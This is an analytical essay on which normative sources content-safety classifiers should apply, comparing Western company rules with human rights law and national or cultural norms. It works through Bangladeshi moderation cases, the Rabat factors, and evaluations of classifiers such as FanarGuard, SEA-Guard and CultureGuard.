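# Whose standards should content-safety classifiers apply? Sources of values beyond Western law and company policy

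## How a content-safety classifier gets its standards

A content-safety classifier is a program that returns a label or score for whether a text or image is harmful. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts and comments, and AI developers run them on users' prompts and the model's responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier that should flag "How to make a bomb", pass "How to make a cake", and judge the model's answer separately from the question. Google's Perspective API, launched in 2017, was simpler and scored comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Google is closing it at the end of 2026.

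Such programs now do work that people did until recently. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models now handle roughly half of the review requests that once went to people at Meta. The company says these models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but staff quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) say the tools miss nuance, especially outside English.

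Both could be right, because a mistake in Meta's tests is presumably a departure from Meta's own rules. The company compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, while the rules, called the Community Standards, stay the same. A model could apply a rule flawlessly in Bengali even if few Bengali speakers would have written that rule.

Every such rule has a normative source, which is the body of law, custom, teaching or opinion that a classifier's standard of harm comes from. What counts as an error depends on this source. A false positive is acceptable content that the classifier marks harmful, and a false negative is harmful content that it marks acceptable, so a false positive under one standard can be a correct removal under another.

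### A joke about exams

Shahid and Vashistha (2023), in *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, interviewed 19 Bangladeshi Facebook users whom the company had penalised for breaking its rules. One was a student they call Hamid. A friend marked the end of final exams by asking a student group, "Who is willing to burn effigies of the semester?" Hamid replied, "Will burn tomorrow". Facebook removed the reply for inciting violence.

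We can't estimate how often this happens from this sample, because everyone in it had already had trouble with Facebook, all but one were men, and all were highly educated. It is also unclear from the interviews whether a program or a person removed Hamid's reply. Many participants assumed it was a program because they thought no human could have missed the humour, and Facebook did add a Bengali classifier for violence and incitement in 2021. If a classifier removed the reply, somebody's judgement about harm could have influenced the decision at five points.

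A classifier's standards start with its list of harm categories. Someone decided that incitement to violence is a harm to look for, so the classifier may flag talk of burning things. Hardly anyone disputes that category, but others are more open to dispute. Qwen3Guard's nine categories include "Unethical Acts" and "Politically Sensitive Topics", and the latter covers false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Developers often borrow their lists. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses one called S-Eval, with 9 broad risks and 28 subdivisions, on the grounds that a new proprietary standard could introduce its own biases. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) starts from the 12 hazards of MLCommons, a non-profit industry body, so that results stay comparable across systems. These are sensible reasons, but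 a borrowed list still brings its first author's view of harm into products whose makers may never have debated it.

The policy comes next, and its written rules for which content counts as harmful can be very short. One rule for Meta's Llama Guard 4, reproduced in *CourtGuard* (2026), reads, "AI models should not encourage or describe self-harm or suicide." Whoever writes a policy on incitement has to decide whether jokes are exempt and whether to judge a reply alone or together with the post above it. The second question is probably the one that mattered for Hamid. "Will burn tomorrow" could reasonably be read as a threat on its own, but his friend's question makes clear that it comes from a student glad to be done with exams. Perspective took a single short text as input, so the same words got the same score regardless of who wrote them or what they were replying to.

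The published rule can also differ from the one given to labellers. Google's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's labelling instructions required only one of the two.

A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy together with the content, so its operator can change the rules without retraining it. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default policy of 8 dimensions and 27 categories, which an operator can narrow, widen or supplement with new rules at the time of use. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy prompt. The policy can therefore draw on any normative source that someone writes down, but a Bangladeshi student has no more say than before unless the operator lets him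 write the prompt.

Values also enter through the choice of annotators, the people who label the examples used to train and test a classifier. The classifier's makers may ask annotators for their own views or ask them to apply a given rule. If the annotators for Bengali saw sentences about burning without the surrounding conversation, or knew the language but not how students talk, they would have taught the classifier to treat Hamid's reply as incitement. Researchers showed that Google's Perspective over-flags African-American English, but Google never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the problem.

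Models now do part of this labelling. The Qwen team had several of its own language models label examples and vote, with a small set of human labels for reference. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models may well repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

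An aggregation rule then turns several annotators' labels into one label or score. If three of five annotators call Hamid's reply a threat and the other two recognise the joke, a majority vote records a threat, and the classifier's training data contains no sign of the doubt. Qwen3Guard keeps some of that doubt by labelling an example "controversial" when a strict and a loose version of the model disagree about it. This is better than nothing, but disagreement between two versions of one model is a poor substitute for disagreement between two groups of people.

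Standards enter last through the threshold, the score above which the operator treats content as harmful, and through the action that follows. Researchers who used Perspective chose thresholds ad hoc, such as 0.7, and often did not report them. Even a reported threshold was hard to interpret, because Google had normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike a real comment section.

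Qwen3Guard's test results give an idea of how much it matters where a classifier draws the line between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard counts "controversial" content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The scores below are for its largest version on two sets of English prompts. F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of flagged content that is harmful with the share of harmful content that is flagged.

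| Test set | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The model is the same in all four cells. Most likely, the people who labelled the two test sets disagreed about where harm begins, which would explain why each mode is accurate on one set and mediocre on the other. The Qwen team calculates its headline average using whichever mode did better on each test set, which comes close to choosing the standard after seeing the answers.

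The penalties also differed. Hamid's comment was removed. Another participant, Zahid, teased a friend with "Who will be attracted to a fat pig like you?" and Facebook restricted his activity for three days. Shafiq, a journalist, wrote a post against violence towards Hindus during a religious festival. Other users reported it, Facebook restricted him for a month, and he lost money because he could neither advertise nor sell from his business page. An operator that imposes penalties like Shafiq's has good reason to set a higher threshold than one that only attaches a warning.

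### An endearment about skin colour

Shafiq also gave a hypothetical example. He said his grandmother might tell someone that their dark-skinned son is "a black diamond", and mean it fondly. He asked, "How can you moderate her affection using the Western community standards?" He did not report that Facebook had flagged or removed such a remark.

If a classifier did flag the remark as racist, the cause could lie in any of the five places. The category of racial hatred may itself be a poor fit. Shafiq thought Facebook's version reflects racial conflict in the West and translates badly to Bangladesh. The policy might forbid remarks on skin colour with no exception for praise. Annotators who had never heard the phrase used kindly might label it a slur, or a majority of them might outvote the few who had. A low threshold would also flag a borderline score that a higher one would let through.

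The exam joke and the endearment need different fixes, though. Nobody in Hamid's story disagrees about incitement, and a reader in Ohio who saw both messages would get the joke. Shahid and Vashistha note that Western users also assume a machine is responsible when moderation lacks common sense. More context or a better model would probably prevent the mistake about the joke. But a classifier could interpret the language, the speaker and the affection correctly and still flag "black diamond", because its policy treats any appraisal of a child's skin colour as harmful. Some Bangladeshis would agree with that policy. Shafiq himself half agreed, saying that people like him had recently learnt not to comment on skin colour but his grandmother had not. The disagreement therefore exists within his family as well as between Dhaka and California, and a more accurate classifier won't settle it.

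### What the builders of these tools report

For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts who detect harmful content or build language tools, most of them for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) or Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. Twelve worked in universities and four on trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the four languages.

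Several people described toxicity models that had absorbed Western values. A Swahili researcher gave the example of "dawg", which Americans use for a buddy but which is disrespectful to call someone in Kenya. The researcher also said that "fat", an insult in America, is a word for beauty and opulence in Africa. Perspective got both words wrong "by applying American scale", the researcher said, which would mean that the same American standard made it miss an insult in one case and flag a compliment in the other. A practitioner at Meta gave the example of "Allahu Akbar" (God is great), which people say in everyday joy and sorrow. Western news reports mostly print the phrase next to terrorism, so models that learn from those reports pick up the association.

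People within the same country also disagreed about what was harmful. A Tamil researcher said that the gig workers companies hire, usually men, would rate "you are my sweetheart" harmless, whereas victims of sexual harassment and people who had received such comments recognised them as part of the harassment Indian women face online. These accounts are all experts' recollections and do not measure how much Kenyans and Americans, or men and women, differ in general.

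The experts attribute other failures to scarce data. Tamil and Quechua build long words out of many parts, and multilingual models are trained on too little of either language to master it. Without access to posts, researchers cannot follow hate speech as it changes. In the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" (spots), but by 2022 they had moved on to a line from a popular song. Lacking better data, companies use Bible translations for Quechua and an old dictionary for Arabic. Some failures come from software designed around English. One standard tool reduces a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a root that means "sprout", so the message goes undetected. Shahid and colleagues argue that data are scarce because platforms have closed off researchers' access to posts and invest little in languages that bring in little revenue.

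A classifier can make errors because it has learned too little of a language or because its labels reflect one culture's usage. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Western values don't make the insult more acceptable in Hindi, so the model had probably learned too little Hindi, and more data should help. It would not help with "fat" if the people labelling the data still have American usage in mind.

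### What "Western" covers

"Western legal and corporate policy" covers American free-speech law, European statutes, and the rules that companies write for themselves. The main American source is the First Amendment, whose influence Shahid and Vashistha see in the rules of the big platforms. The European statutes include Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and more recently the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Meta's Community Standards are company rules despite their name, since a community standard in the proper sense is what a defined community, by its own procedures or shared judgement, treats as acceptable speech.

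The label "Western" is rough. The First Amendment protects much hateful speech that German law punishes, and companies forbid much that is lawful in both countries. Classifiers also make errors on Western languages. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective misreads German as more toxic. Some rules now come from outside the West. Qwen3Guard, a Chinese classifier that is free to use, covers 119 languages and dialects, and the S-Eval list merges the safety policies of different countries, according to *ConsisGuard* (2026). Still, the label correctly points to the distance between the people who write the most widely used rules and someone like Hamid, who has to live with them.

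There are five main alternatives. International human rights law offers a standard that most states have already accepted by treaty, with tests for when a restriction on speech is justified. National law and regional norms are set by legislatures, courts and conventions closer to the people who live under them. Indigenous and customary law can recognise harms that state law barely addresses, such as the spread of a song or story outside the group entitled to it. Religious traditions have developed teachings on slander, insult and blasphemy over centuries. Rules can also come from the affected community, meaning the people whom the speech injures or whose own speech the classifier keeps taking down.

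## The case for one international standard based on human rights law

Of the alternatives to Western law and company policy, human rights law has the widest formal acceptance. Its central text on speech is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which 170 states had ratified by 2018. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, David Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, proposed that social media companies adopt it as their standard. Bangladesh joined the Covenant in 2000, so a platform that followed it could tell a user in Dhaka that their own country has agreed to the standard, which no company can say of its own rules.

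The treaty also binds the government, which is a better reason for citizens to accept its rules than the government's signature, especially if they had no say in choosing that government. *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2019) says that many governments use the label "hate speech" against dissenters, critics and non-believers. Kenyan guidelines from 2017 told platforms to take down, within 24 hours, accounts that spread "undesirable political contents" during elections. A classifier built to enforce national rules would enforce that one too. A company committed to the Covenant could reply that Kenya has ratified it and that it forbids such vague restrictions. The reply may not work, and the UN's guidance for businesses asks them only to respect rights as far as they can when local law conflicts. But the company would still have a stronger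 argument than one that could cite only its own terms of service.

### What Articles 19 and 20 require

Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds, across borders and in any medium. Its third paragraph allows restrictions on expression under three conditions, which lawyers call the three-part test:

- **Legality.** The restriction must be "provided by law", and the law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids. Secret rules fail.
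- **Legitimacy.** The restriction must protect an interest on a closed list: other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health, or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must actually protect that interest and be the least intrusive way of doing so.

The burden of proof lies with whoever restricts the speech. The speaker does not have to show that the speech was worth protecting.

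Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The prohibition need not be criminal, and it must itself pass the three-part test. Together the two articles divide speech into what a state must prohibit, what it may restrict if it can justify doing so, and what it must leave alone. The middle group is large, which makes it hard to derive labels from this law.

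Words such as "hatred" and "hostility" are hard to define, so the UN's human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, to clarify them. Some 45 experts took part. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action appears in OHCHR's *Annual report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan recommends defining incitement as statements about a national, racial or religious group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members. Advocacy, under its definition, requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. The plan also lists six factors for judging whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime. States have agreed to the Covenant, but it is less clear that they have agreed to the six factors, because experts adopted the plan and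 states attended only as observers.

### The exam joke under the six factors

The table applies the Rabat factors to "Will burn tomorrow", Hamid's joke about burning effigies of the semester. The last column covers a classifier that receives only the three words of the reply.

| Factor | What a court should ask | The exam joke | Can the classifier assess it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What was the social and political situation? | Final exams had just ended | No |
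| Speaker | What standing did the speaker have with the audience? | A student among students | No |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite? Recklessness is not enough | He meant to join in a joke | No |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative was it? | Short, with no person or group named | Partly |
| Extent | How public was it, and how large was the audience? | One reply in a student group | No |
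| Likelihood | Would it probably have led to action against the group? | No group was in danger | No |

The word "tomorrow" makes matters worse because it suggests imminence, which the last factor concerns. The classifier also cannot tell whether Article 20(2) applies, because the reply doesn't mention what will burn. The article protects national, racial and religious groups, so it would not cover a semester.

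A court would easily clear Hamid. *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary of the Rabat test, explains that a statement must meet all six parts to count as a criminal offence, and Hamid's meets none. Removing a post is much milder than prosecution. Kaye argues that companies should still give the six factors weight in their decisions, though they need not apply them as a criminal court would.

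The platform already has much of the missing information. An operator could give the classifier the friend's question along with the reply, the size of the group and the kind of account. Kaye wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence alone could not evaluate a speaker's intent, an audience or the circumstances in which speech leads to violence. That now looks too strong for a joke like Hamid's, which a current language model could probably recognise in context. The likelihood of harm is more difficult to judge because it depends on events outside the platform. Coded language is also more difficult, as with the new words Kenyans found between elections to express old hatreds. For both problems, Kaye recommended reviewers who had learned from the communities concerned, and this advice has held up better than his claim about artificial intelligence.

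### From the treaty to platform rules

In 2018 Kaye proposed that companies treat human rights law as the "authoritative global standard" for speech on their platforms, in place of varying national laws and their own interests. They would include the Covenant's principles in their terms of service and apply the three-part test when deciding what to remove. The idea was fairly far from the mainstream at the time, as Douek (2019) recalls in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech*, but it gained ground quickly. By September 2019 Facebook had said it would look to human rights standards for some of its judgements.

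The three-part test applies at several of the points where values enter a classifier. Legality concerns the policy and the instructions to annotators. Google's Perspective would probably have failed this part, because its public definition of toxicity did not match its labelling instructions. Necessity concerns the threshold and the action that follows. Kaye lists more than a dozen things a company can do about a post, including attaching a warning, slowing its spread, hiding it in one country or stopping the author from earning money on it. A company that deletes a post should be able to explain why none of the milder steps would have worked. A company whose classifier can only output "ignore" or "delete" has not considered those steps.

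Kaye also warned that automated tools built on the understandings of a company's home country risk serious discrimination against users elsewhere. He wanted rigorous audits, and consultation with the people affected before the rules were final. For example, talking to a wide range of Indigenous groups might help companies recognise cultural and artistic context when they make rules about nudity. He proposed a universal standard, with local people helping decide what a given image or phrase meant.

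### "Death to Khamenei"

Meta's Oversight Board applies a version of this approach. The Board is funded by Meta but reviews the company's moderation decisions independently, and its charter directs it to human rights norms on free expression. In July 2022, someone posted a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. Gizmodo describes the cartoon as showing the beard of the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, grasping a chained and blindfolded woman in a hijab. The caption read "marg bar... Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", and Meta removed the post.

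The Oversight Board reversed that decision in *Iran protest slogan* (2023). Iranians often use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei", and the government was violently suppressing protests at the time. Given the social, political and linguistic situation in Iran, the Board concluded that the phrase was "a rhetorical, political slogan, not a credible threat" (quoted in The New Arab, *Meta's oversight board allows 'Death to Khamenei' Facebook post*). Its reasoning relied on context and likelihood, two of the Rabat factors.

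The case is good evidence that a universal standard can accommodate cultural difference. The rule against credible threats stayed the same, with no exception for Iranians, and the Board corrected Meta's reading of a Persian phrase. The decision also protected a dissenter whom a classifier built on Iranian law would presumably have silenced.

The case is weaker evidence that the method works at scale, because the decision came about six months after the post and concerned one slogan. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, Meta accepted the ruling but pointed to its limited ability to know anyone's intent. It then allowed people to use the slogan "in the context of the ongoing protests in Iran". A policy-reading classifier could follow that instruction, but someone would have to tell it whether protests were going on and write a similar exception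 for every other slogan that sounds worse than it is.

### Unequal errors as discrimination

The Covenant can also be used to assess whether classifiers discriminate. Article 2 guarantees its rights without distinction by race, sex, language, religion or other status. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), applies this to language models that moderate content. If a model performs much worse in Amharic or Haitian Creole than in English, speakers of those languages lose more lawful posts or get less protection from abuse. The UN human rights office has cautioned that such underperformance can be discrimination. On this view, the gap between Perspective's scores for an insult in Hindi and in English may have been a rights problem as well as a technical fault.

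Wisniak prefers human rights law to the ethics frameworks that many AI companies write for themselves. Those frameworks are voluntary and inconsistent, while human rights law binds states and includes a right to a remedy. Wisniak also objects to leaving bias correction to the companies, because they then decide what counts as discrimination and when it has occurred. Poorly paid workers around the world now do the labelling, but culturally similar groups in places like Silicon Valley often still write the guidelines.

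The report identifies possible harms across the industry but does not measure how often moderation models cause them. Some of its most striking figures come from other studies, including one which found that a model trained on a larger dataset was twice as likely to associate Black women's faces with the word "criminal". That study concerned images of faces, and a text classifier may behave differently. Wisniak also acknowledges that language models may turn out to be better than existing moderation, which has its own biases and inconsistent human decisions. The legal argument still holds, because it gives auditors a reason to compare error rates between languages and groups, whatever the comparison shows.

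### A law written for states

The Covenant binds governments, not companies such as Meta. Defenders of a single standard usually respond by citing the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. These say that companies have a responsibility to respect rights wherever they operate. The principles are not binding, but Kaye argues that companies should follow them because companies have so much power over public life. In Myanmar, for example, Facebook's failure to deal with incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had consequences normally associated with the actions of a state.

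This is a fair argument for responsibility, but some parts of the law are hard to apply to companies. Kaye accepts that a company cannot properly assess threats to national security, and he would have it act on those grounds only when a state gives a lawful order. A company also has ordinary reasons to remove speech that a state must permit, as when a knitting forum deletes posts about football. The Covenant is also harder to apply when a classifier checks a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot has no right to free expression. The three-part test can still protect the user's right to seek information, but it is no longer obvious what "speaker" and "intent" mean.

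The more serious difficulty is that human rights law often doesn't settle how a classifier should label a post. Suppose a company wants to ban a derogatory word for an ethnic group. Kaye says the word on its own would not be subject to restriction under human rights law, but he lets the company ban it as long as it explains its reasons in advance. The same would apply to a rule against remarks on skin colour, including the grandmother's "black diamond". Two companies could therefore follow Kaye's advice and still train classifiers that label the word and the remarks differently.

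Kaye answers that national laws raise hard questions too, and that companies should publish decided cases until the rules become clear, as courts do. That would help, and decided cases make good training examples. Until there are many of them, human rights law settles the extreme cases and, for those in between, regulates how a company reaches its decisions. Operators can use it to identify rules that are too vague or penalties that are too harsh, but it will seldom determine how an annotator should label a borderline joke.

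### Is human rights law Western?

The drafting history of human rights law only partly supports the charge that adopting it would replace one Western standard with another. Peng-chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India helped to write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, on which the Covenant builds. Most of Africa was under colonial rule at the time and had no say. By 1966 dozens of newly independent states had joined the UN, and the General Assembly adopted the Covenant with no votes against.

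Article 20(2) in particular is hard to describe as a Western export. The Soviet Union and its allies pressed for it with support from many Asian, African and Latin American states, while the United States and Britain opposed it. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it entered a reservation to keep Article 20 from limiting its free-speech law. Moving a platform from First Amendment thinking to the Covenant would therefore be a real change. Some of the article's supporters, however, were governments with an interest in broad powers over speech.

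Regional instruments give mixed support for a single standard. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 protects the expression of opinions "within the law", which could be read as allowing any restriction a government passes into law. The African Commission, which oversees the charter, has rejected that reading. Its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression uses the three-part test and, for hate speech, a list of factors very close to Rabat's. The ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, adopted in 2012 by the association's then ten Southeast Asian member states, also recognises free expression, but it adds that governments must consider rights in their regional and national context, including cultural and religious backgrounds.

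That clause could be a sincere defence of local values, or it could be a convenient one, since some of the governments that signed it imprison their critics. Human rights groups in the region have taken a different view, and they seem no less Asian than their governments. FORUM-ASIA (2019), a network of such groups, reviewed the Rabat Plan's shortfalls and its influence on campaigning, and looked towards a successor for the plan's tenth anniversary.

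The objection is stronger against the content of the law. The Rabat experts recommended that states repeal their blasphemy laws, because human rights law protects believers from hatred but not beliefs from ridicule. Someone who regards an insult to the sacred as a grave harm in itself would label many posts differently, however many cultures took part in writing the law. The Covenant does allow restrictions to protect morals, but the UN committee that interprets it says these must not derive "exclusively from a single tradition". A devout community therefore cannot have restrictions based only on its own tradition.

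### What moderators think of universal rules

People who have tried to apply global rules are mostly pessimistic about them. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six online workshops held in June and July 2022 with 33 moderation professionals, who had 230 years of combined experience. They came from companies such as Meta, Twitter and Discord, and from universities and non-profits. They listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped how moderation worked and imagined how it could work better.

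A main theme was "one size fits none". Participants described global policies that mostly Americans had written and that became vaguer as companies tried to make them fit everyone. A researcher at Twitter said that privacy and intimate imagery mean different things in Saudi Arabia and Finland, but that the company could not have a separate policy for each country. Another participant, who also moderates a community, did not know what to do about a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Deleting it would impose American usage, while leaving it up would expose people to a word many find misogynistic.

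The same professionals thought neutrality was impossible, and still wanted platforms to choose their values and enforce them consistently while taking context into account. Those aims conflict on a large platform. Susan Benesch, who runs the Dangerous Speech Project, suggested a compromise close to Kaye's, with universal definitions like those already in international law but moderation that differs between cultures. She was uneasy about this too, because users sometimes have terrible ideas, but she saw the alternative as imposing the views of "over-educated cultural elites from a few countries" on everyone else.

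Blackwell recruited partly through existing contacts, and the participants were largely Western, white and highly educated, so the workshops show insiders' views of these rules, not those of users in Dhaka or Nairobi. The participants were also complaining about policies that companies had invented, and human rights law might do better. But people who know that "marg bar" can mean "down with" would still have to be involved before the classifier removes the post.

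## The case for national law and regional norms

Human rights law leaves most speech between the extremes for each state to decide. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the United States protects it, and each country can explain its choice by its own history. Germans also elected the legislature that passed their law, and they can challenge a conviction in a German court. They have no comparable control over rules that a company wrote in California. This argument for national law is strong in a democracy, but it loses its force where a government uses the law to silence its critics.

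Law covers only part of what people find harmful, though. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) argue in *FanarGuard* that users may tolerate a chatbot's factual errors but often find its violations of their norms harmful or alienating. Customs also differ between neighboring countries. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) report in *SEA-Guard* that the ritual Buddhist bathing during the Songkran new year festival comes at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand. Advice about the ritual that suits Myanmar would therefore be inappropriate in Thailand.

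People who share a language may not share standards. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. It also mentions the word "xífù", which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. Builders of local classifiers tend to use "culture" for both differences in values, as with marriage, and differences in language, as with "xífù", so a better test score can come from handling either one better.

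### How FanarGuard scores an answer about frog meat

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is OK to eat frog meat, and it replies that frog is generally safe and a delicacy. Most safety classifiers would pass this answer. FanarGuard, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute built for Arabic and English, scores answers from 1 to 5 on both harmlessness and cultural alignment. This answer should score well on harmlessness but badly on cultural alignment, because it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. An operator can set a separate threshold for each score to decide how much cultural norms should count.

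The builders started with complaints from users of Fanar, an Arabic-centred chatbot, about answers the users thought clashed with Arab norms. They sorted these complaints into themes and added other topics to broaden coverage. The final list includes polygamy, inheritance, halal food, apostasy, secularism and homosexuality.

Language models wrote 22,264 questions on these topics, and several models then answered them under one of two instructions. The first was to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values, including Islamic, Christian and Jewish principles. The second called for "contemporary Western liberal democratic values" and was meant to produce misaligned answers. Google Translate turned the English material into Arabic.

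Four language models then rated every answer. The team averaged their ratings for harmlessness but took the lowest for cultural alignment. Ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 2, for example, would produce a harmlessness score of 4 or a cultural score of 2. Taking the lowest rating is cautious if the main worry is causing offence, but it also trains the classifier to mark answers down more often than most of the judges did.

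The two scores also overlap. The models' instructions for judging harmlessness included "alignment with Arab culture and Islamic values" as well as ordinary safety, so an operator who ignores the cultural score will probably still enforce some cultural norms through the safety score.

### What an error of 0.79 shows

To test the classifier, three people rated 1,448 answers for cultural alignment, again from 1 to 5. On average, each person's rating differed by 0.80 points from the mean of the other two. The best version of FanarGuard differed by 0.79 points from the mean of all three, so it matched the group about as closely as one rater matched the other two.

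This is a good result, but it does not show that the classifier rates answers as well as a person does. The mean of three ratings is a steadier target than the mean of two, which makes the classifier's task slightly easier. A classifier can also keep its average error low by giving scores near the middle, even if it is poor at telling respectful answers from offensive ones. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree, detects this weakness better. It was 0.64 for the human raters and 0.54 for FanarGuard.

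The human benchmark was rather noisy. Fatehkia and colleagues looked at 17 answers on which the raters disagreed most. Four concerned debatable questions, such as religious critique, and five seemed to be rating mistakes. Most of the others involved invented facts or factual questions that may have made raters uncomfortable.

The cultural training data clearly helped. Versions trained only on general safety data had correlations of just 0.13 and 0.15 with the human raters. But Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model that served as one of the four judges, had an error of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.52 with only written instructions. Most of FanarGuard's ability to apply Arab norms was evidently already available in a Chinese model that nobody had trained for the purpose. FanarGuard's main advantage over Qwen may be cost, because it is far smaller.

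### Ten passes per item in SEA-Guard

SEA-Guard, from researchers at AI Singapore, Google and the Thai research institute VISTEC, covers eight languages, including Burmese, Thai, Tamil and English. The team listed 53 topics, from food and etiquette to ghosts, lotteries and territorial disputes, and combined them with seven countries. A language model turned each combination into guidelines, and another wrote questions in the voices of six characters, such as a foreign visitor or a local of a given generation. Four models answered the questions.

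A language model then labelled each item ten times, reasoning afresh on every pass. It could choose among five levels, each of which has a severity value:

| Level | Severity |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0 |
| Safe-Sensitive | 0.25 |
| Sensitive | 0.5 |
| Sensitive-Harmful | 0.75 |
| Harmful | 1 |

The item's harmfulness score is the average severity over the ten passes. Suppose a question about a religious taboo gets one vote for Safe-Sensitive, four for Sensitive, three for Sensitive-Harmful and two for Harmful. Its score is

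(1 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.65.

Scores below 0.33 count as safe, scores above 0.66 as harmful, and the rest as sensitive, so this question is "sensitive" but close to "harmful". If one Sensitive vote had been Sensitive-Harmful, the score would have been 0.675 and the label "harmful".

In the team's tests, scores based on ten passes matched human ratings of severity more closely than scores based on one. But the spread of votes measures one model's uncertainty, not disagreement among Thais or Filipinos. A model that is wrong about a Burmese custom could make the same mistake in all ten passes, and its label would look certain.

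Thirty-two native speakers who had grown up in the region checked 100 items each. They judged 79.51% good throughout and another 12.25% awkwardly written but correctly labelled, so they considered about 92% of the labels right. The remaining 8.24%, mostly in Burmese, were poor in both writing and labelling. But the sample was small for a training set of 870,000 items per language. Only two reviewers were Thai and two Filipino, so reviewers checked at most 200 items in each of those languages. The reviewers were graduate students who had first passed a test of English and of understanding safety texts, and they were verifying existing labels. People labelling from scratch may well disagree more.

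Tasawong and colleagues tested the classifier on the cultural parts of SEA-SafeguardBench, a test set the same five researchers built for the region. The scores below measure how well each classifier ranks harmful items above safe ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Classifier | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard, 12 billion parameters | 80.0 | 74.3 |
| ShieldGemma (Google), 27 billion | 78.0 | 60.5 |
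| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba), 8 billion | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta), 12 billion | 64.4 | 57.2 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for SEA-Guard, 79.5 and 75.2. Either way, it comes first on both tasks, but by only about two points, and with a different runner-up on each. The average for prompts combines very different results on easy and hard cases. On cultural prompts in the test's "in-the-wild" set, SEA-Guard scored 99.0 in Southeast Asian languages, and several general classifiers scored above 95. On the harder set, which concerns generating content and most needs local judgement, SEA-Guard scored only 61.7 despite its local training data, and ShieldGemma scored 59.4.

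The team also found that adding general safety data made the classifier worse on cultural content. If that holds elsewhere, an operator may have to run two classifiers, or choose between one that is excellent on general harms such as bombs and fraud and one that is better on cultural taboos.

### Adapted English data and real Taiwanese posts

NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to produce local data, which adapts an existing English safety dataset without human input. One language model picks out the examples with cultural content, and another replaces the names, foods, festivals and other references with local ones. For an Indian audience, a request for another joke about Jews might become a request for one about Sardars, Sikh men who are the subject of many Indian jokes. Google Translate then produces versions in eight languages, including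 Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

A panel of models relabels each adapted example, and the pipeline keeps only those whose new label matches the original English one. This guards against errors in the rewriting, but it also discards the examples that would reveal a difference between cultures. If an English example praising frogs' legs was labelled "safe" and the panel judged the Arab version harmful, the pipeline would discard the example. The remaining examples mostly reflect American judgements about harm, with local nouns substituted.

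Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 score across eight tests only slightly, from 81.69 to 82.78. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms may miss harms specific to one culture. They also found that the model sometimes made superficial changes or none. CultureGuard is useful for applying a known standard in more languages, but it would do little for a community whose standard differs.

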